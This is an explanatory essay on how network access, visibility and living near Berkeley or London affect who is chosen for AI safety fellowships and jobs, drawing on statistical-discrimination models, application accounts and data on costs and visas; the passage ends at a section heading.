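# How networks and visibility shape who is picked for AI safety research

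## How AI safety picks people who have little record to show

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its technical side includes experiments on language models, mathematical theory about how such systems behave, and methods for testing and monitoring them. Most newcomers are early in their careers or come from another discipline, and they usually enter through a short mentored programme. The people who run those programmes, and the employers and funders who later consider these applicants, have to choose among people who have published little or nothing on the subject. They rely partly on indirect signs of promise, some of which depend on whom an applicant knows and where they live.

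*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of hiring in the field, found no reliable headcount for this year and used an estimate from 2023. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that everyone working on safety at the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. The training programmes are large by comparison. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, but it doesn't explain how it reached that figure.

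MATS pairs early-career fellows with established researchers, called mentors. It is the largest of these fellowships, according to Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). It has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021 and now runs three cohorts a year. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors, most in Berkeley and the rest in London.

### The usual route and who decides

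*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 guide, sets out the steps for newcomers. They take a five- or six-day introductory course from BlueDot, a training organisation, and perhaps a month-long engineering bootcamp called ARENA. They then do a part-time, unpaid, online research project, by default through SPAR, which admits roughly one applicant in five. The next step is a full-time, paid, in-person fellowship, and the guide estimates that 3 to 10% of applicants get in. The AI company Anthropic took 32 people from more than 2,000 applications for its Anthropic Fellows Program in autumn 2025. A job or a research grant follows the fellowship. People who already have several machine-learning publications can skip the early steps.

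Fellowships influence who ends up in the field more than any other step. MATS, a fellowship programme, reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI safety or security, but this figure doesn't measure how many would have done so anyway.

Staff choose who gets into the courses and bootcamps. In SPAR, mentors choose, and SPAR warns applicants that each mentor has their own criteria. A candidate can be rejected even when a mentor wants them. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), a candidate describes being rejected from every SPAR project they had applied to. Two mentors who had interviewed the candidate then wrote to ask whether they had got in, and were surprised to learn they hadn't. The mentors had apparently misunderstood how selection worked. The candidate spoke to Kairos, the organisation that runs SPAR, and got a place.

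At MATS, staff and mentors share the decision. Staff screen a general application and also set standardised tests for experimental research. Mentors then read the applications to their own "streams" (a stream is one mentor's or mentor group's place in the programme), interview some applicants and rank them. According to MATS, a matching process combines the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own. Staff also influence the mentors' part of the process, since the job description in MATS's *Program Talent Manager* includes writing work tests and guiding mentors through the selection.

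A hiring manager or research lead decides who gets a job, and one of a very small group of grantmakers decides who gets a grant. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate of 30 to 60 grantmakers working on AI safety worldwide. At ARM Fund, for example, a principal investigator writes up the application and scores it from −5 to +5, according to the fund's *Our grantmaking process*. Other fund managers read the write-up and add their scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average clears a threshold of about 2.5 to 3. If the investigator gives +4 and two colleagues give +1 each, the average is 2 and the fund rejects the application. The scores are not independent of one another, because the colleagues read the investigator's assessment before they score.

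### Why the decision is hard

Applicants with "little record" may still have published research. The *Roadmap* guide relays anecdotal evidence that the median person accepted to a full-time fellowship has a first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference, or something equivalent. That is an achievement, but a junior author's paper mainly shows that the author can complete a project. Selectors want to know which problems the applicant would choose, and the paper often doesn't show this because a supervisor chose the problem.

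Research taste is the ability to judge, before results are in, which research problems and approaches are worth pursuing. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and its report describes taste as perhaps the most essential of the skills the field is short of, and the hardest to develop. The report treats scoping projects and setting priorities without constant guidance as part of the same skill.

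Research taste is hard to judge from a short record. Testing whether an idea was any good often takes months, as *Research Taste Exercises* points out, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. In an invented example, one researcher picks a fruitful problem half the time and another a third of the time, and each has tested six ideas over two years. If the outcomes are independent, the weaker researcher will have at least as many successes as the stronger one about 38% of the time. An applicant fresh from university may have tested one idea, or none.

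Supervision is scarce too. A MATS fellow can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, and each mentor can take only a handful of people. A poor choice uses up a large part of that mentor's capacity, which is one reason employers rely heavily on references from people they trust. Reviewers also have little time for each application when a programme receives thousands. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that even the best ways of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with later job performance, and concludes that programmes probably lose many promising people for fairly random reasons. Yet it also reports that many fellowships leave places unfilled.

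### What stands in for a record

A taste proxy is an observable sign that selectors use in place of a track record to estimate research taste. Five are common:

- a reference, meaning an assessment that someone who has worked with the candidate gives on request;
- a place in an earlier programme, which tells the selector that somebody else has already said yes;
- public writing, such as a blog post or a replication of a published result;
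- an interview in which the candidate has to come up with research ideas on the spot;
- a work test, a timed task meant to resemble the job.

Programmes combine these differently. The table shows what the candidate in the *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* faced at five of them. Astra is a fellowship at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. ERA is in Cambridge, England, and LASR is in London.

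| Programme | References | Tests | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | None | None; essays for each project | 30 minutes with a mentor |
| MATS | Two | Coding test; work tests from some mentors | Varies by mentor |
| Astra (experimental track) | Two, shared with MATS | Coding test; five-hour research exercise; some work tests | 30 minutes |
| ERA | Two, after the first round | None | Recorded answers, then an hour live |
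| LASR | None | Coding and machine-learning test | Final round |

The same candidate listed the requirements of several other programmes. Excluding one whose policy the candidate didn't know, five of the nine paid in-person programmes in the full list ask for references, and none of the three unpaid online ones does. References therefore become common at about the stage where programmes start to provide money and desk space. OpenAI's new Safety Fellowship fits this pattern. It requires letters of reference but no particular academic credentials, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026).

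The referees need not come from AI safety. This candidate's two were a manager at an insurance company and a professor in another area, and both Astra and ERA made offers. (The candidate did write of wanting to "return" to Constellation, so the place was not new to them.)

### What mentors asked one applicant

*My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes how mentors responded to one applicant for the summer 2024 cohort, who had been rejected in earlier rounds. Forty mentors were taking applications. The applicant answered the questions set by 13 of them, and three of those 13 offered an interview. Another nine invitations came from mentors outside that group. The applicant had twelve interviews and received five offers, which they later learned was unusual. One of the offers came from a mentor whose questions the applicant had never found time to answer. The whole process took 31 hours.

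Most interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes. The most common topic was research ideas for a specific question the mentor planned to work on, such as how to detect deception by a model, and mentors often pressed the applicant to make an idea more concrete. Career plans and logistics were the next most common topics, followed by technical machine-learning questions and prior experience. Nobody asked for a formula or a story about overcoming a challenge. The applicant regretted spending hours on the mentors' past papers, since some mentors had moved on to unrelated problems.

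The items on the CV that drew most interest were work on WMDP, a benchmark for removing hazardous knowledge from language models, and a spell at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. A survey paper on AI deception and a background in software engineering drew few questions. The applicant concluded that research experience close to the mentor's own interests counts for much more than other experience, and that a lack of it probably explained the earlier rejections. It is sensible for mentors to look for such experience, but people get it mostly by already being in the field.

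After the interviews, each mentor sent MATS a ranking, and MATS made offers from the top down. According to one invitation, a mentor was interviewing nine of 200 candidates for one place. But Neel Nanda, who leads a MATS stream on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), commented that he holds no interviews and relies heavily on a work task.

*My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an applicant for autumn 2026 who had three papers in mathematics and automated planning but no machine-learning experience on their CV. By then MATS had added a research taste test of about an hour and a half, in which candidates proposed hypotheses about a fictional scenario and decided which follow-ups to run first. Eight of the nine streams turned this applicant down. The ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, made an offer after a 25-minute interview about a paper the applicant had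 received the day before. This applicant thought an essay had won them the interview, whereas the 2024 applicant thought written answers mattered less than expected. They could both be right, because the 2024 applicant had METR on their CV and so had less need of an essay. Still, both were guessing at the selectors' reasons, and both were accepted.

### Two communities, and three ways of being known

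Much of AI safety grew out of two overlapping communities. One is effective altruism, a movement that began around 2010 and was strongest at first in Oxford. Its members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many came to rank catastrophe from advanced AI among the world's most pressing problems. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that Coefficient Giving, a funder with close ties to the movement, probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety.

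The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, an online forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, and has a large presence in and around Berkeley. Its members are interested in how to reason well under uncertainty, and many early arguments about the dangers of advanced AI circulated among them. Many people in AI safety belong to neither the rationalist nor the effective altruism community, but the field shares some infrastructure with both. MATS, which selects about 4 to 7% of its applicants, recommends that they use LessWrong for feedback and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation from the effective altruism movement, for guidance. It also tells them to connect with "the AI alignment community".

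Suppose two applicants, Lena in Berkeley and Marek in Wrocław, have exactly the same research taste. Given twenty open problems, they would pick the same three for the same reasons.

Lena used to work with a former MATS fellow, who will recommend her to a mentor. This gives her network access, meaning personal or professional ties to people who select, or to people whom selectors trust. She also posts on LessWrong, and the mentor remembers two of her posts. This adds to her social visibility, which is how likely selectors are to have met, read or heard of her before they judge her application. She went through ARENA and talks easily about "threat models", while Marek talks about what might go wrong. This gives her insider status, meaning that people recognise her as part of the field through her ties, vocabulary, shared beliefs or programme history, regardless of her ability.

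Marek could gain any one of these advantages without the others, and none of them would change which three problems he picks. If some mentors start reading his blog, he becomes visible, but he still has nobody to vouch for him. If his old professor is friends with a mentor, he has access, even though no selector has heard of him. If he spent a winter reading alignment papers, he would sound like an insider in an interview but still know no one.

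Selectors can't assume that real applicants have equal taste. ARENA will have taught Lena some engineering, and a mentor who has read her posts has seen some of her reasoning, so preferring her isn't necessarily a mistake. The mentor hasn't seen any of Marek's reasoning, so his application has to show it.

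## How knowing less about outsiders leads to fewer being chosen

Suppose Lena in Berkeley and Marek in Wrocław have equally good research taste. Networks could still put Marek at a disadvantage in three ways. With unequal access, no mentor considers him, perhaps because nobody told him applications were open. With unequal information, a mentor considers him but knows less about him than about Lena, because the mentor remembers two of her posts and has heard a former fellow describe working with her. With credit for belonging, the mentor knows both equally well but rates Lena higher for being part of the community.

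Although a friend who refers Lena might mention her name, describe her work and call in a favour in one message, the three routes need different remedies. Wider advertising might get Marek's application to the mentor, but it wouldn't help the mentor assess it.

Unequal information is the hardest cause to notice, because nobody has to think badly of outsiders. A selector who wants only the best researchers and reasons correctly will still admit fewer outsiders.

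### How a selector discounts an unclear signal

The usual model of unequal information comes from labour economics. Phelps (1972), in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*, considered employers who can't observe a worker's skill directly and rely on an imperfect indicator of it. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, treated that indicator as a test score equal to true ability plus random noise. The score's reliability is the share of its variation that comes from real differences in ability, ranging from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect test.

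An employer shouldn't take a noisy score at face value. Somebody with a very high score is probably able but probably also had some luck, so the best estimate of their ability lies between the score and the average for their group:

best estimate = reliability × score + (1 − reliability) × group average

Suppose ability follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among both insiders and outsiders. Because the mean is 0, the best estimate of a person's ability is their score times its reliability. Noise increases the standard deviation of the scores to 1 divided by the square root of the reliability. Multiplying the scores by the reliability therefore gives estimates with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the reliability. So the less a selector can tell about the members of a group, the closer the selector's estimates of their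 ability stay to the average.

In an invented example, the reliability is 0.64 for insiders and 0.25 for outsiders. If Lena, an insider, and Marek, an outsider, both score 2.0, the selector's best estimate is 1.28 for Lena and 0.50 for Marek. To reach an estimate of 1.0, Lena needs a score of about 1.56 and Marek needs 4.0.

The reliability of employers' signals does seem to differ between groups in practice. *A Test of Screening Discrimination with Employer Learning* found evidence in American wage data that employers get less reliable signals about black men than about white men at the start of their careers. Traits that employers find hard to observe, such as scores on an armed-forces aptitude test, had less influence on black men's wages than on white men's, and easily observed traits had more.

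Discounting outsiders' scores doesn't by itself leave them worse off on average, as Aigner and Cain pointed out in criticizing Phelps. An employer who pays everyone their estimated worth will pay high-scoring outsiders less than insiders with the same score. But the employer discounts low scores too, so low-scoring outsiders get more than insiders with the same score, and the two effects cancel out.

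Selectors who know less about outsiders tend to give high-scoring outsiders less credit, and low-scoring outsiders more, than insiders with the same scores. These differences can cancel out in average pay, but not when selection has a cut-off. A fellowship either offers a place or doesn't, so extra credit doesn't help a low-scoring outsider who still falls below the cut-off. Aigner and Cain took this argument about cut-offs from the psychologist R. L. Thorndike, and thought it more relevant to college admissions than to the labour market. They doubted that statistical theories explained much discrimination in pay, partly because employers compete for underpaid workers and have reason to develop better tests. Fellowships seem more like college admissions, since places are limited and an applicant can't usually win one by offering to accept a smaller stipend.

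### Why stricter selection widens the gap

The table shows the share of each group whose estimate clears the bar, using the same reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.25.

| Cut-off on the estimate | Insiders admitted | Outsiders admitted | Insider rate ÷ outsider rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 73% | 84% | 0.9 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 1.0 | 10.6% | 2.3% | 4.6 |
| 1.5 | 3.0% | 0.13% | 22.5 |
| 2.0 | 0.6% | 0.003% | about 200 |

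Insiders' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.8, so a bar of 1.0 is 1.25 standard deviations above their average. Outsiders' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the same bar is 2 standard deviations above theirs. Raising the bar to 1.5 puts it 1.875 standard deviations above average for insiders and 3 for outsiders. A bell curve thins out faster further from its middle, so each rise in the bar removes a larger share of the remaining outsiders than of the remaining insiders. When the bar is below the average, outsiders do slightly better than insiders, because only clear evidence of weakness puts someone below it.

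The selector in this example applies the same bar to everyone, without prejudice. The two groups are equally able, and 15.9% of each have a true ability above 1.0. About 159 of 1,000 outsiders are therefore above that level, but the selector admits only 23.

Now suppose Lena and Marek are both exceptional, with a true ability of 2.0. At a cut-off of 1.0, Lena has a 72% chance of getting in and Marek 12%. At 1.5, their chances fall to 32% and 1%.

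AI safety fellowships select strictly enough for this effect to matter. If insiders and outsiders applied in equal numbers, a cut-off of 1.0 would admit 6.4% of all applicants, which is within the 4 to 7% that MATS reports. The effect would be small in an introductory course that accepted most applicants.

### "The outsiders we took did worse"

A programme might check its fairness by comparing how admitted insiders and outsiders do afterwards. Even if the outsiders do worse, the programme may have held them to a higher standard, so the result doesn't show that it was generous to them.

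Under the same cut-off of 1.0, admitted insiders average about 1.38 in true ability and admitted outsiders about 1.19. Anyone who only just clears the cut-off has an expected ability of 1.0, whichever group they belong to. The averages differ because insiders' estimates range further above the cut-off. The selector is rarely confident enough to give an outsider an estimate of 1.5 or 2.0, so most admitted outsiders have estimates close to the cut-off.

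To equalise the two averages, the programme would have to raise the outsiders' bar to about 1.22. That would cut their admission rate from 2.3% to 0.7%, and the programme would reject outsiders with better prospects than some of the insiders it accepted.

The comparison can even hide a bias against outsiders. Suppose the selector requires an estimate of at least 1.1 for outsiders but only 1.0 for insiders. Admitted outsiders then average about 1.28, still below the insiders' 1.38. Economists call this the infra-marginality problem. Fairness depends on how selectors treat people at the margin, but the data usually give an average over everyone admitted.

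Later performance is also an imperfect test of selection for other reasons. Bramoullé and Huremović (2017) note in *Promotion through Connections* that researchers may wait years for a measure of quality, and that being selected may itself help connected and unconnected people by different amounts. For example, a fellow with friends in the field might gain more from the same fellowship. Programmes also see results only for people they admitted, which weakens measured correlations (range restriction). The mentor who judges a fellow's success may also be the one who chose them (criterion contamination).

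### When selectors read their own kind better

So far the difference in reliability has been an assumption. Cornell and Welch (1996) gave a reason for it in *Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination*, supposing that employers judge applicants more accurately when they share a background. Everyone in the model knows that the groups are equally able, and employers have no preference for their own group. Even so, an employer who hires the best prospect from a large pool is likely to hire someone who shares their background.

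Cornell and Welch represented better judgement as a larger number of signals. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, explain that all the signals come from the same distribution, but members of the favoured group can send more of them. A mentor might pick up ten small cues from how Lena discusses an experiment and only three from how Marek does. Extra signals make the employer's estimates of the favoured group vary more, whatever the underlying distribution. As the number of candidates per place rises, the probability that the favoured group fills every place approaches one.

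Several assumptions make this result so stark. Fain (2016), in *Screening Discrimination in a Broader Context*, points out that the main model has a single firm, that its first choice always accepts, and that all employers belong to the majority. The firm also sees only signals that are hard to read, although any employer can read years of education off a CV. Insiders almost always supply the worst-looking candidate as well as the best-looking one, but this doesn't hurt their chances because the firm picks the best-looking candidates first.

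Fain relaxed these assumptions in simulations where firms of both kinds competed for workers. The firms became segregated because each could better judge workers of its own kind, but the minority's job prospects and median wages hardly changed. Whether AI safety resembles the original model or Fain's version depends on who selects applicants. A mentor who came from physics might judge other physicists well, offsetting the advantage LessWrong regulars have with a colleague who judges them well. If nearly all the mentors come from the same circles, little offsets the advantage of applicants from those circles.

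Cornell and Welch expected the effect to be strongest where quality is very important but hard to observe. Research taste fits that description closely.

### Telling the routes apart

Benson, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2023), in *Discrimination in Hiring*, worked out what favouritism and unequal information each imply for the people who get hired. The table applies their results to insiders and outsiders, and adds unequal access, assuming that being seen is unrelated to ability.

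| Route | Chance of admission once a selector looks | Average ability of admitted insiders | Spread of ability among admitted insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal access | Same as outsiders | Same as outsiders | Same as outsiders |
| Unequal information | Higher, if selection is strict | Higher than outsiders | Smaller than outsiders |
| Credit for belonging | Higher | Lower than outsiders | Larger than outsiders |

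Giving insiders credit for belonging is equivalent to setting them a lower bar. If reliability is 0.64 for everyone and the bar is 0.8 for insiders and 1.0 for outsiders, the selector admits 15.9% of insiders and 10.6% of outsiders. The admitted insiders average 1.22 and the admitted outsiders 1.38, the opposite of the pattern under unequal information. Raising both bars by 0.5 increases the ratio of admission rates from 1.5 to 1.7, a slower increase than under unequal information.

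People can favour members of their own group without being hostile to outsiders. In *Endophilia or Exophobia*, Feld, Salamanca and Hamermesh had university graders mark exams that randomly did or didn't carry the students' names. On average, the graders favoured students of their own nationality but didn't mark other nationalities down. But when a fellowship has a fixed number of places, an applicant who gets in through such favouritism takes a place from someone else.

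*Racial Screening on the Big Screen* examined 7,000 films and found that those with non-white casts earned more on average than other films, and that their earnings varied less. This pattern would be expected if studios set a higher bar for such films before agreeing to make them.

Benson and colleagues tested their predictions on 48,755 newly hired salespeople at a large American retailer. Managers were more likely to hire people of their own race. Several explanations fit that pattern, so the researchers compared the hires' later sales. Among black and Hispanic managers and workers, same-race hires sold more on average than cross-race hires, and the variance in their sales was 82% as large. This suggests that managers had better information about applicants of their own race. Among white and black managers and workers, the differences were small, and the researchers think several forces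 may have cancelled out.

The study also had to allow for the possibility that people work better under a manager like themselves, which would raise both the average and the spread of performance among same-race hires. Similarly, a mentor and fellow who share a vocabulary might get more done in their weekly hour. Nobody has a measure of research taste as objective as the retailer's sales figures.

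Bramoullé and Huremović use only candidates' records and the decisions made about them, not later performance. If a jury knows things about a connected candidate that aren't on the CV, the CV will predict the jury's decision less well. A favour raises a candidate's chances however strong or weak their CV is, whereas extra information can help a candidate with a weak CV but hurt one with a strong CV, who has more to lose from bad news than to gain from good news.

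Bramoullé and Huremović separated the effects of favours and information in academic promotions in Spain, where a lottery chose the juries, so some candidates were connected to jurors by chance. Unconnected candidates for associate professor had about a 9% chance of success, and a connection added 7.5 percentage points. About three-fifths of that increase came from favours and two-fifths from information. For full professor candidates, who have longer records, they found favours but no sign of an information effect. Italian promotions showed the same difference between junior and senior posts.

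The junior posts more closely resemble AI safety fellowships, so ties to mentors plausibly bring both useful knowledge and unearned credit. But mentors aren't chosen by lottery, and without some form of random assignment it is hard to separate the effect of a connection from the effect of whatever led the person to make it.

### Where the model fails

The model assumes that selectors know how reliable their own impressions are. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies selectors who take the highest scores without discounting noisy ones. The result then reverses. With a cut-off of 2.0 on the raw score, the selector in the example admits 15.9% of outsiders and 5.5% of insiders, because noisy scores produce more extreme values. The admitted outsiders average only 0.76 in true ability, compared with 1.62 for the insiders, so in this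 case the bar for outsiders was too low.

Emelianov and colleagues prove that requiring equal admission rates always improves the average quality of the people chosen by selectors of this kind. The proof doesn't apply to a selector who already discounts correctly.

Selectors can also discount outsiders' scores too much. Suppose the mentor treats those scores as having a reliability of 0.16 when the true figure is 0.25. At a cut-off of 1.0, the outsiders' admission rate drops from 2.3% to 0.09%, and the few who get in average about 1.70, well above the insiders. Averages alone don't distinguish this honest mistake from credit for belonging. The mistake may be easy to make about beginners. *Racial Disparities in the Screening of Candidates for Software Engineering Internships* argues that firms know less about intern candidates than about candidates for full-time jobs and screen them less intensely,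 so beliefs about groups carry more weight.

Equal ability is another strong assumption, since insiders' training may make them better on average. The gap in the example also depends on outsiders' ability not varying much more than insiders'. If outsiders came from so many backgrounds that their ability had a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, with the same amount of noise, about 15% of them would clear a bar of 1.0, compared with 10.6% of insiders.

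Unequal information could itself create differences in ability. Fang and Moro describe a model by Lundberg and Startz in which people decide how much to invest in their skills before they look for work. The return on that investment depends on whether employers can see it, so people invest in proportion to reliability. At the reliabilities in the example, outsiders would invest about two-fifths as much as insiders.

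Finally, the model covers only people who have applied, not how they decided to apply. *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which candidates for a technical coding task applied with CVs that either showed or hid their age and gender. Hiding these details made people who didn't fit the stereotype for the task more willing to apply. If Marek expects a mentor to pass him over, he may not put in the 31 hours that one successful MATS applicant put into applications. A programme could then admit insiders and outsiders at the same rate even though many able outsiders never applied.

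## How living near Berkeley or London changes who is noticed

Marek could reduce a mentor's uncertainty about him by moving to Berkeley. Many of the field's organisations and shared offices are in its two main hubs, London and the area around Berkeley and San Francisco. After a few months in either, Marek might be a much stronger candidate even if his research taste hadn't changed.

### How concentrated the field is

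A current count of AI safety organisations by city is hard to find, so the best evidence comes from job adverts and fellowship places. *Alignment related jobs outside of London SF*, a forum post probably from 2023, used the 80,000 Hours job board. Of the board's 112 roles tagged AI safety and policy, 61 were in San Francisco and 16 in London, or 69% between them.

*Jobs*, a list of openings for people who want to work on AI safety, gives a rougher count for 2026. Excluding grants and vacancies at animal charities and global health groups, it listed about 53 roles in AI safety and governance between 23 February and 6 March. Nineteen gave the Bay Area as a location and seven gave London, about half in total. The count depends partly on judgement about which roles belong to the field, and one employer, the Center for AI Safety, posted seven of the 19 Bay Area roles. The drop from 69% to about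 half isn't good evidence that the field is spreading out, because the two lists differ and the second count covers only 12 days.

Ten of the 53 roles were marked as entry-level, and none was in the Bay Area. Three were at German universities, two each were in London, Washington and Chicago, and one was remote. A two-week window can easily miss the large Berkeley fellowships, which recruit at set times of year. Still, a beginner looking for an ordinary job in Berkeley during those two weeks would have found very little.

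Fellowships are at least as concentrated as jobs. Of the winter 2026 streams with a location listed in MATS's *Stream overview*, eight are in the Bay Area, six in London and two in Washington. These figures count mentors' groups rather than fellows, most of whom have historically worked from Berkeley, according to MATS's *Summer 2025* page.

The AI industry as a whole looks more spread out. Site Selection's *Bay Area Bonanza* counted 122 of the 500 highest-valued AI companies, just under a quarter, in San Francisco, Palo Alto, Mountain View, San Jose and Santa Clara, and 19 in London. The comparison is loose because companies and jobs are different units.

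| Unit and date | Bay Area | London | Elsewhere or remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 roles on the 80,000 Hours board, about 2023 | 61 | 16 | 35 |
| About 53 roles on the *Jobs* list, early 2026 | 19 | 7 | 27 |
| 16 MATS streams with a location, winter 2026 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 500 highest-valued AI companies | at least 122 | 19 | up to 359 |

Job boards also miss posts that employers fill without advertising. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), which analyses three years of adverts, lists this as a limitation and adds that one advert can cover several hires. If employers fill unadvertised posts with people they have already met, the adverts understate the advantage of living in a hub.

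Living near Berkeley or London can be an advantage even for remote jobs. *The Safe AI Forum is hiring an Events Associate* advertises a remote role with a strong preference for people in the UK, on the US East Coast or in the Bay Area. The Center on Long-Term Risk prefers its summer fellows to work from London, though someone there replied to the 2023 post that one fellow had been fully remote the year before.

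Local groups are much more widely spread than jobs. *Bryce Robertson's Shortform* announced a map of more than 100 in-person AI safety communities around the world. *In-person AI safety communities* (2026) includes groups in Tokyo, Buenos Aires and Bulgaria, as well as AI Safety Poland, which runs courses, reading groups and project groups. Marek could learn a lot there, but he'd be less likely than someone in Berkeley or London to meet a mentor who was choosing fellows.

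### From a desk to a reference

If Marek moves to Berkeley, he first needs somewhere to work alongside other researchers. MATS tells its applicants that they can apply for office space at FAR Labs in Berkeley and at LISA, the London Initiative for Safe AI. Some programmes also provide workspace. Pivotal Research, a nine-week London fellowship, seats its fellows at LISA. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship offers workspace at Constellation in Berkeley, although fellows can also take part remotely, according to the Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *OpenAI Safety Fellowship 2026*.

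Mox, a coworking space in San Francisco, runs a guest scheme through partner organisations. *Introducing the Mox Guest Program* tells people at those organisations to ask their employer about access, and invites out-of-town visitors to get in touch directly. Marek could write as a visitor, but once he settled in the city without an employer, neither route would obviously fit him. Many of the guest desks therefore go to people whom someone has already selected.

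From this desk, he can follow conversations that he couldn't have followed from Wrocław. *AI Safety Hub Free Agency* describes LISA and Constellation as places to share ideas and find mentorship, and often as a newcomer's first contact with the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, so a single shared office can hold a noticeable fraction of the people who select researchers.

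Some of what they know never gets written down. *What 3,654 job postings tell us* complains that insights about which skills the field needs often pass between people who happen to meet at effective altruism conferences. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, one reason researchers outside universities gave David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, for not publishing at machine-learning venues was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Over lunch, Marek might hear that a mentor has switched to a new question, which he couldn't learn from the mentor's past papers.

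Then a researcher at the next table wants someone to repeat an experiment over two weeks, and Marek offers. The researcher risks very little by saying yes. Afterwards, the researcher knows how Marek reacts when a result doesn't fit and which follow-up he would run first, neither of which an application form shows.

A researcher who has met an applicant can vouch for them. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for his research team, Dovetail, told Transformer that "if it's someone I already know, it's just so much easier." He has to vet a stranger from scratch. Choosing people he knows saves him time, so he would have a reason to prefer them even if he thought strangers were just as able.

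In the earlier model, if the move made an exceptional Marek as easy to judge as Lena, his chance of clearing a bar of 1.0 would rise from 12% to 72%, the same as Lena's. The chance for an applicant of average ability would rise from 1.0% to 1.9%. Only people more than about 0.3 standard deviations below average would have a lower chance if they were better known. These figures are based on invented reliabilities, but they show that people could gain a lot from moving to a hub even if they learned nothing there.

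Newcomers have long acted as if moving to a hub helps. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS and co-founded LISA, wrote that without programmes like MATS, junior researchers would get funding, move to a hub and hope a mentor answered their emails. Kidd was defending MATS's usefulness, so he had a reason to make the alternative sound bleak. Employers open offices in hubs too. In *Announcing our San Francisco office*, UK AISI, the British government's AI safety institute, gave hiring more top talent as its first reason for opening there.

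### Who can't make the move

People who already have a fellowship place pay little to move to Berkeley or London. For autumn 2026, MATS offers $5,000 a month, housing, meals, and immigration support for the Berkeley office. Pivotal pays £6,000 to £8,000 for its nine weeks, with meals and help towards accommodation. People who move first, hoping to make contacts, have to cover their own costs, and they have the fewest contacts to begin with.

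A job recently advertised by 80,000 Hours pays $136,000 to $176,000 in San Francisco and $104,000 to $135,000 for somebody working remotely elsewhere in the United States. The San Francisco salary is about 30% higher, which gives a rough idea of the extra cost of living there, though some of the difference may reflect competition from technology companies for staff.

Fellowships are also short, and one doesn't lead straight into the next. Pivotal's early 2026 cohort finished on 10 April, and the MATS autumn cohort began on 28 September. Somebody who did both would have gone more than 24 weeks without a stipend from either. Waiting in Berkeley would cost nearly $20,000, assuming $3,500 a month for rent and food. People with savings or parents who can help may be able to afford this. Others go home, or take a job that leaves no time for research.

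Applying also takes unpaid time. The candidate in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* spent 22 hours on the MATS application, 13 of them on questions for particular streams, and was turned down.

The effect of caring duties is harder to measure. A stipend and a room don't help someone who can't leave a child or a sick parent for ten weeks. MATS says it is open to remote participation in autumn 2026, but prefers fellows to come to Berkeley or, for some streams, London. In 2025 it decided such requests case by case, mainly according to the mentor's preference. A carer who couldn't travel therefore needed a mentor who liked the application and was also willing to work remotely.

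Visas can rule out a move. The H-1B is the usual American visa for skilled workers sponsored by an employer, so it matters more for a first job than for a ten-week fellowship. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions. The usual fees had been $2,000 to $5,000 (Pavithran, 2026, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*). The new payment would equal 57% to 74% of the first year's pay for a post at the San Francisco salary that 80,000 Hours advertises.

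The rule mainly affected workers still outside the United States, and Pavithran notes that it generally exempted students already in the country. A Polish graduate of an American university could therefore be far cheaper to hire than an equally good graduate who had stayed in Wrocław. Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026) reports the White House's claim that the rule cut requests for processing at American consulates by nearly 97%. That figure covers every industry and doesn't show how many safety researchers stayed away.

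Employers don't currently have to pay the fee. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled for 20 states that had challenged it (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). Trump still extended the rule in September, until September 2027, but a second court blocked it on 30 September (National Law Review, *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee*, 2026). The government has appealed against the first ruling and intends to collect the money if the courts allow it, so employers who hire from abroad now may still be billed later.

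Two other changes could matter more for beginners. The government has proposed a separate $103,265 fee that would also apply to people already in the country, including foreign students looking for their first job. According to National Law Review, this fee isn't yet in effect. Hindustan Times reports that the visa lottery, which used to be random, now gives better odds to higher-paid jobs. This probably hurts junior researchers at non-profits more than engineers at large AI companies.

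Moving to London wouldn't easily solve this for Marek, because Poles have needed a visa to take a job there since Britain left the European Union. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, policy work often means living in Washington or Brussels, and some government posts require citizenship or a security clearance.

### Whether hubs make researchers better

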